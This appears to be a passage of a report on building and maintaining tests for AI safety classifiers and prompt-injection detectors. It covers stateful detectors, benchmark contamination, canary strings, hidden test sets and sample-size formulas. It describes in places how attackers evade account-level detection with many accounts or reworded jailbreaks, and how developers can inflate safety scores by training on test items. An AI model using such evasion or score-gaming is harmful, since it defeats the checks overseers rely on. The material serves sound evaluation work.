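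Some detectors flag accounts for sending borderline queries rather than similar ones. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* describes a method that flags an account if it sends many inputs for which the classifier's two most likely labels have nearly equal probabilities. For a safety classifier with two labels, these inputs have scores near 0.5. A test made up of deliberately ambiguous prompts could trigger this detector even if no two prompts were alike.

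A stateful defence helps protect a service if attackers behave as its designers expected, so a test of the whole service may include it. The result then applies to an attacker who tries several wordings from one account, but not to a person who asks once or an attacker who spreads the attempts over many accounts. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* acknowledges that attackers can get around account-level defences by using many accounts.

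### When recognition is useful

Recognising known attacks is valuable if the same attacks keep coming back. Project Arachnid, a Canadian system, searches the web for known images of child sexual abuse and close matches. It processed more than 160 billion images between 2017 and September 2023, according to Terre des Hommes, a children's rights organisation. A hash list that finds only known images can still help remove many copies of them. A high detection rate on known material fairly measures this work, and is misleading only if the operator presents it as the rate for new material.

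The usefulness of recognising repeated inputs depends on the share of attacks that are repeats, as the antivirus rates from 2010 roughly illustrate. If 95% of the malware that users meet is already known, G DATA would catch 97.7% of it and PC Tools 94.6%. If only half is known, the rates would fall to 80.3% and 57.9%. The gap between the products grows from 3 percentage points to 22, so the retrospective result matters much more to a buyer who faces mostly new malware.

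The share of repeats can also fall because the defence works. Attackers who find that a known jailbreak no longer gets through have a reason to change it or write another, and the defence's performance on new attacks then matters more. Peng and colleagues argue that rapid retraining suits cases in which each failure does little damage, because the developer has time to respond before the harm adds up. If a single answer could cause serious harm, retraining after the first successful attack may be too late.

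## How to build and refresh a safety test set

A safety test set becomes less useful as developers learn its items, so its maintainers have to hide the items, replace them, or both. Artificial Analysis says there is no common standard for testing guard models. Its own comparison uses three public datasets from 2023 and 2024, and developers of newer guards could have trained on all three.

Maintainers can choose from several designs, and many test sets combine them:

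| Design | Protects against | Leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private set run by a third party | Training and tuning on the items | Leaks when the classifier runs on its developer's servers | Outsiders cannot check the items |
| Practice set beside a hidden official set | Training on the official items | Learning the style that both sets share | Twice as many items |
| Vendor's withheld set | Rivals training on the items | The vendor's familiarity with its own sources | Users have to trust the vendor |
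| Items newer than the classifier | Training on the exact items | Old requests that circulate again | Constant collection and labelling |
| Generated items | Memorising a fixed list | The generator's habits | Human review |
| Scheduled replacement | Exposure that builds up over time | Changes in difficulty | New items for every edition |

### A hidden official set

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry nonprofit MLCommons, combines a third-party test with a practice set. It tests chat systems rather than classifiers alone, but a classifier test could have the same structure. Three suppliers produced 24,000 English prompts in 12 categories of harm (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool. Developers practise on one, and MLCommons keeps the other confidential and uses it to grade systems. It also holds reserve prompts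 that it can rotate into the official set.

MLCommons makes only a tenth of its 12,000 practice prompts openly available, and developers have to request the rest, although its website calls them all public. The licence forbids training on the prompts. MLCommons also bars its suppliers from selling the same prompts to anyone else. It does not run the official test on demand, which limits how much developers can learn from repeated scores.

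Both sets come from one pool, so a developer who tunes a system on the practice prompts can learn the suppliers' style and do better on the official prompts without having seen them. In the planting experiments on MuSR, most of the gain from training on test items carried over to items outside the training data. Suppliers were also allowed to write several variants of one prompt, as long as the variants were not essentially the same, so a random draw can put one variant in each set. Reserving one supplier's prompts for the official set would give a stricter test.

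Every AILuminate prompt comes from an imagined malicious or vulnerable user, and the grade depends on the share of responses that break the rules, so a chat system that refused everything would get the top grade. Red Hat warns of the same problem in tests of guardrails and recommends mixing prompts to block with prompts to allow. Its own example shows why a comparison needs both kinds. A guardrail made of text patterns allowed 96.7% of acceptable prompts and a small trained classifier allowed 97.7%, but the text patterns caught only 16.5% of the prompts they should have blocked, while the classifier caught 82.3%.

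### A vendor's withheld set

Lakera, which sells a prompt-injection detector, keeps the data for its PINT benchmark private so that nobody can train on it. The first version has 3,007 English inputs, including real chat messages, public documents, and "hard negatives", which are acceptable texts with words or patterns common in attacks. Lakera chose the proportion of harmful inputs to resemble what it sees in practice. The evaluation code is public, and researchers can ask for access to the data.

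Some attacks in the PINT set may be familiar to the detectors it tests, even though the set is withheld. Some come from public datasets, which other developers may have used for training, and others come from Lakera's own database of attacks. Lakera promises never to train its detector directly on PINT inputs, but it could still train on other attacks from the same database. Its detector could therefore have the advantage of a familiar source, much like a classifier tested on a random split. Reporting results for the public and proprietary attacks separately would help readers judge this advantage, and including attacks from several vendors would reduce it.

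Lakera's *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* claims that overfitting has made all public benchmarks for prompt-injection defences uninformative. This claim goes further than Fomin's results, in which detectors lost accuracy on unfamiliar datasets but still did much better than chance on most of them. Lakera also has an interest in promoting its own benchmark, PINT. It has planned for overfitting to PINT too, with a mechanism for producing updated versions.

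### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique random code that a publisher puts in every file of a test set. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. A tester can also give a language model the first half of the code and ask it to continue. If the model produces the second half, it almost certainly trained on a document with that code.

Both uses depend on other people's cooperation. The filter works only if developers look for the code, and anyone who copies the prompts into a new dataset can leave out the code. Paraphrases and translations of the prompts lose it too. So a model that can't complete the code may still have trained on the prompts.

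The completion test also fails for a classifier that outputs only a label or a score. A publisher could instead plant decoys, such as harmless nonsense sentences that the dataset labels as harmful. If one classifier flags half of the decoys and others flag 2%, that classifier has probably trained on the dataset. The publisher would have to exclude the decoys when scoring classifiers, and the decoys would catch only developers who trained on the labels without checking them.

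AILuminate relies mainly on keeping its official prompts confidential. Ghosh and colleagues list canary data and unique identifiers for test items among the measures it did not adopt.

### Items newer than the classifier

A classifier can't have trained on an item written after its last update. The retrospective antivirus tests used this principle with new malware. LiveBench, a test of general language models, applies it by publishing new questions every month from sources newer than the models' training data, according to *EnigmaForge* (2026), which presents a benchmark of generated puzzles.

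A safety test needs items newer than the last change to any part of the system, including its threshold and its list of blocked prompts. To compare several classifiers on the same items, the tester needs items newer than the latest update to any of them. New items can still repeat old ones because people keep reposting well-known jailbreaks, so the tester also has to search for near-duplicates.

Replacing the test prompts every month would probably cost more for safety than for mathematics or programming, where software can often check the answers. People have to label each safety prompt under a written policy, and they sometimes disagree. The new prompts also stop being new once the developer retrains the classifier on recent traffic.

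### Generated items

Templates and language models can produce new items much faster than people can. *EnigmaForge* generates each puzzle from a seed and proves that it has exactly one solution, so its developers see no need for secrecy. Nobody can prove that a safety prompt is harmful, or that two prompts make different requests. A classifier developer can also run a public generator many times and train on the output, which makes new items from that generator largely familiar to the classifier. The maintainer should therefore keep at least some of the seeds and templates private.

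*EnigmaForge* also describes a benchmark that keeps its answers private but lets the public check results using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Keeping the answers private would add little protection to a classifier test, because there are only two possible answers and a developer who has the prompts can label them without help.

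*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) introduces a safety benchmark that its maintainers can renew by rerunning an automated pipeline. The pipeline generates candidate prompts and selects those that work against a few development models. The selection rule strongly affects difficulty. On models not used to build the benchmark, the average attack success rate was 53.1% for prompts selected at random and 81.8% for those that worked on the most development models. Two editions could differ greatly in difficulty if the maintainers changed the rule or the development models.

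Generated items also tend to repeat the generator's most common phrases and topics. The classifier's training data may contain the same patterns, because developers often use language models to write it. Templates can produce many near-duplicates. For example, 20 requests in 50 framings each make 1,000 prompts.

Human reviewers can remove items that make no sense or have the wrong label. For AILuminate, 15 volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism. Together they read at most 750 prompts across four languages, which is enough to notice common faults but not rare ones. To reduce repetition, the maintainer can cluster the prompts by meaning and limit how many come from any one cluster or generator. MLCommons requires suppliers to submit their templates so that it can trace variants to their source. The tester should also include some items written by people and report the results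 for those items separately. If a classifier catches 95% of the generated items but only 75% of comparable human-written ones, it may have learned the generator's style.

### Replacing a saturated test

A test also needs replacing if nearly every model gets a top score. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports this for a set of prompts that request disallowed content. Recent models do so well on it that it no longer gives OpenAI a useful measure of progress. OpenAI therefore created a harder set with longer conversations, closer to those in its products, and published results on both. In the category for violent wrongdoing, the share of answers that were not unsafe was:

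| Model | Older set | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 81.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 100% | 79.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 74.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 100% | 65.7% |

The four models' scores were too close to tell apart on the older set, but they span 16 points on the replacement. OpenAI ran the same models on both sets, so the lower scores on the replacement come from the change of test. OpenAI planned to stop publishing results on the older set soon afterwards, which would make it harder to compare later models with earlier ones. The safeguard models are classifiers that label text under a policy supplied by the user, but OpenAI tested them here as chat models, a use it does not recommend.

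For classification itself, OpenAI published internal results alongside results on two public datasets:

| Classifier | Internal test (accuracy) | OpenAI's 2022 dataset (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, an internal model | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The internal scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because the internal test counts an item as correct only if the classifier gives the right label under each of several policies. If a classifier were right 90% of the time on each of six policies, and its errors were independent, it would get all six right only 53% of the time.

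The differences between classifiers are more informative. Safety Reasoner leads gpt-oss-120b by 20 points on the internal test, but by only 2 and 5 points on the public ones. The internal test may separate the models better because it is harder and its prompts are less exposed. It may also favour Safety Reasoner if OpenAI developed that model on similar policies and data, which outsiders cannot check.

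### Comparing scores across editions

New items may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a lower score does not always mean that the classifier got worse. Suppose version 1 of a classifier caught 85% of the old set last year, and version 2 catches 82% of a new set this year. Running both versions on both sets separates the change in the classifier from the change in the test:

| | Old set | New set |
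|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 85% | 76% |
| Version 2 | 93% | 82% |

Version 2 is better than version 1 by 8 points on the old set and 6 on the new one. The 2-point difference could come from exposure to the old set during the past year or from chance. The new set is 9 points harder for version 1, unless version 1 had already gained from exposure to the old set. This comparison requires a working copy of version 1. A tester can keep a copy of a downloadable model, but a hosted version is available only while the provider supports it.

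If version 1 is no longer available, the tester can use an anchor set, a fixed group of old items that stays in every new edition. Since these items do not change, a change in the anchor score must come from the classifier, exposure, or chance. MLCommons uses a similar safeguard for AILuminate. It periodically adds new prompts to the official set and looks for statistical differences between results on new and old prompts. If every system does worse on the new prompts, they are probably harder. If one system does unusually well on the old prompts, those prompts may have leaked to its developer.

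Anchor items wear out too, so the maintainer has to replace some of them in each edition. Each edition then shares items only with its neighbours. Comparing more distant editions requires linking them through the editions in between, and the margin of error grows with each link. If each comparison between neighbouring editions has an independent margin of error of 3 points, a comparison across four links has a margin of √4 × 3 = 6 points.

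The maintainer can reduce these problems by matching the difficulty of old and new items from the start, using matched pairs as in the comparison of published and newly written prompts. Using the verdicts of the classifier under test to match difficulty is a mistake. If the maintainer dropped every new item that version 1 catches, version 1 would score 0% on the new set, while a rival classifier with different weaknesses could do much better.

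Maintainers also need a rule for reporting results from old versions. Developers who publish results from a superseded version of AILuminate must state that they are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". Scientific papers may still report such results alongside those from the newest version.

### Outside checks on a secret set

If a test set is secret, outsiders can't check it for wrong labels or near-duplicates. HiddenLayer's *evaluating prompt injection datasets* argues that public benchmarks remain essential for transparency. HiddenLayer develops its own detector, but the case of AdvBench supports its argument. Golchin and Wetter could measure the near-duplicates in AdvBench because anyone can download it. If it were private, readers would have little reason to doubt that its 520 items were all different requests.

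After retiring each edition, the maintainer can publish it with the labels, the intent clusters and every classifier's verdicts so that outsiders can recompute the scores. To prove that the published set is the one used in the test, the maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of the file before the test, because changing even one item would change the hash. But people may rely on a faulty score for a year before anyone can find the fault.

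Some test prompts remain dangerous after they are retired from a test set. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) withholds its attack prompts, partly because they could help attackers. It publishes its scoring rules and the measured error rates of its automated judge, but keeps the prompts, responses and scoring records for authorised auditors. One MLCommons member organisation has reviewed the code for the attacks. That review is a useful check, though one by an organisation outside MLCommons would be more independent.

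Maple and colleagues also argue that developers can train on open prompts and tune their systems against open judges, which raises scores without making the systems safer. They say BenchRisk, an assessment of benchmarks, found that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity. Releasing a small public sample can be a compromise. AILuminate's public sample lets outsiders examine about 1,200 prompts from the same pool as the official set.

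### How many requests a test needs

To tell whether a classifier catches fewer new requests than old ones, the tester needs enough requests in each set. For detection rates p₁ and p₂,

requests per set = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a test finds a difference only 5% of the time if none exists. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of finding the difference if it does exist. Telling 90% from 85% takes

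7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 682

or about 680 independent intents in each set. Smaller differences take many more:

| Old rate | New rate | Intents in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 196 |
| 90% | 85% | 682 |
| 90% | 88% | 3,834 |

These numbers refer to distinct requests. If each request has five wordings and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier design effect example, the tester needs about 573 requests per set instead of 682, but has to write and label 2,865 items.

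The same formula applies to acceptable requests. Distinguishing a false positive rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 430 acceptable requests in each set.

Many safety tests have too few distinct requests within single categories of harm. Maple and colleagues started from 24 prompts per category and transformed them repeatedly, which is one reason they don't publish each system's results by category. For a rate of 90% on 24 independent requests, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 12 percentage points. AILuminate has 1,000 official prompts per category, which would be enough to detect a 5-point difference if they were all distinct requests.

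### A protocol from start to finish

Suppose a team has a private test set of 700 harmful and 450 acceptable requests, with one wording each. The team's classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones, but the developers have used the set for two years. The team wants to know whether the classifier catches new harmful requests at the same rate, and a drop of 5 percentage points would matter.

1. The team freezes the classifier, its threshold and the written policy, so that nothing can change in response to the new items.
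2. Writers who have not seen the classifier's verdicts produce 900 harmful and 600 acceptable requests, with the same mix of topics and styles as the old set. The acceptable ones include ordinary requests and some with alarming words. XSTest, one of the datasets in the comparison by Artificial Analysis, has 250 safe prompts of the second kind.
3. The team searches the training data and the old test set for exact copies, rewordings and translations, and people judge the close matches. This removes 60 harmful and 50 acceptable requests. If another company made the classifier, the team searches the public datasets that the company names and treats the overlap it finds as a minimum.
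4. Annotators label old and new items together, without knowing which are new. The team checks every disagreement against the policy and drops items that remain unclear. This removes 40 harmful and 30 acceptable new items, and none of the old ones.
5. The team groups the new items by intent. The remaining 800 harmful items form 700 clusters, and the 520 acceptable items form 450.
6. The team turns off caches in the testing tool, the gateway and the guardrail, and checks the logs for hits. It sends the old and new items once each, in random order, on the same day, and stores every score and verdict.
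7. The team averages the verdicts within each cluster, then averages across clusters, separately for old and new items.

Acceptable items need refreshing as well as harmful ones, because developers learn about these too, for example when users complain about a false alarm. A test with new harmful items and old acceptable ones could therefore give a realistic detection rate but a false positive rate that is too low.

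For the error bars, the team treats each cluster's average as one observation. With C clusters,

standard error = (standard deviation of the cluster averages) / √C

This accounts for related wordings, because each request counts once. The results might be as follows, if all the wordings of a request get the same verdict:

| | Old items | New items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90.0% ± 2.2 | 85.0% ± 2.6 | −5.0 ± 3.5 |
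| False positive rate | 4.0% ± 1.8 | 6.0% ± 2.2 | +2.0 ± 2.8 |

The detection rate is lower on the new items, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The change in the false positive rate could easily be due to chance. If the team had pooled the old and new items, it would have reported a detection rate of 87.5% and missed the drop.

The new requests may still be harder, so the team also runs a reference classifier that trained on neither set, as in the matched-pair comparison. If the reference classifier's detection rate falls from 80% to 77%, exposure to the old items might explain only the other 2 points of the tested classifier's 5-point drop. But the margin of error on those 2 points could be as large as 5.5 points, depending on how often the two classifiers make the same mistakes. A test set that is large enough to detect the drop may therefore be much too small to show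 what caused it. The team can report that the tested classifier catches about 85% of requests like the new ones, but not that it memorised the old set.

### Retiring exposed items

After the test, the developers will want to study the 105 new harmful requests that the classifier missed. If the team shows the developers all 105 and then removes them from the test set, only the 595 requests that the classifier caught will remain. Retesting the same version on those would give a detection rate of 100%.

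The team can divide the new clusters into two random halves before anyone sees the verdicts. The developers may study and train on one half, which the team then removes from the test set. The team keeps the other half sealed and uses it as the anchor set for the next edition. It can then retire the old set completely and publish any of its items that are safe to release.

The team keeps a log of who has received each test item so that it can track exposure. If it sends an item to a hosted classifier whose provider may keep prompts for training, it should treat the item as exposed to that provider. If an item appears in a paper or a public bug report, the team should treat it as exposed to all developers. When one wording of a request is exposed, the team should retire the whole intent cluster (every wording of that request), because the other wordings are no longer fresh.

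If each request takes 20 minutes to write, check and label, a new edition with 700 harmful and 450 acceptable requests takes about 380 hours of work, not counting rejected candidates. A monthly schedule like LiveBench's would take about 4,600 hours a year. A small team could instead start a new edition when the team finds from its log that many items have been exposed, or when the attacks in real traffic no longer resemble those in the test.
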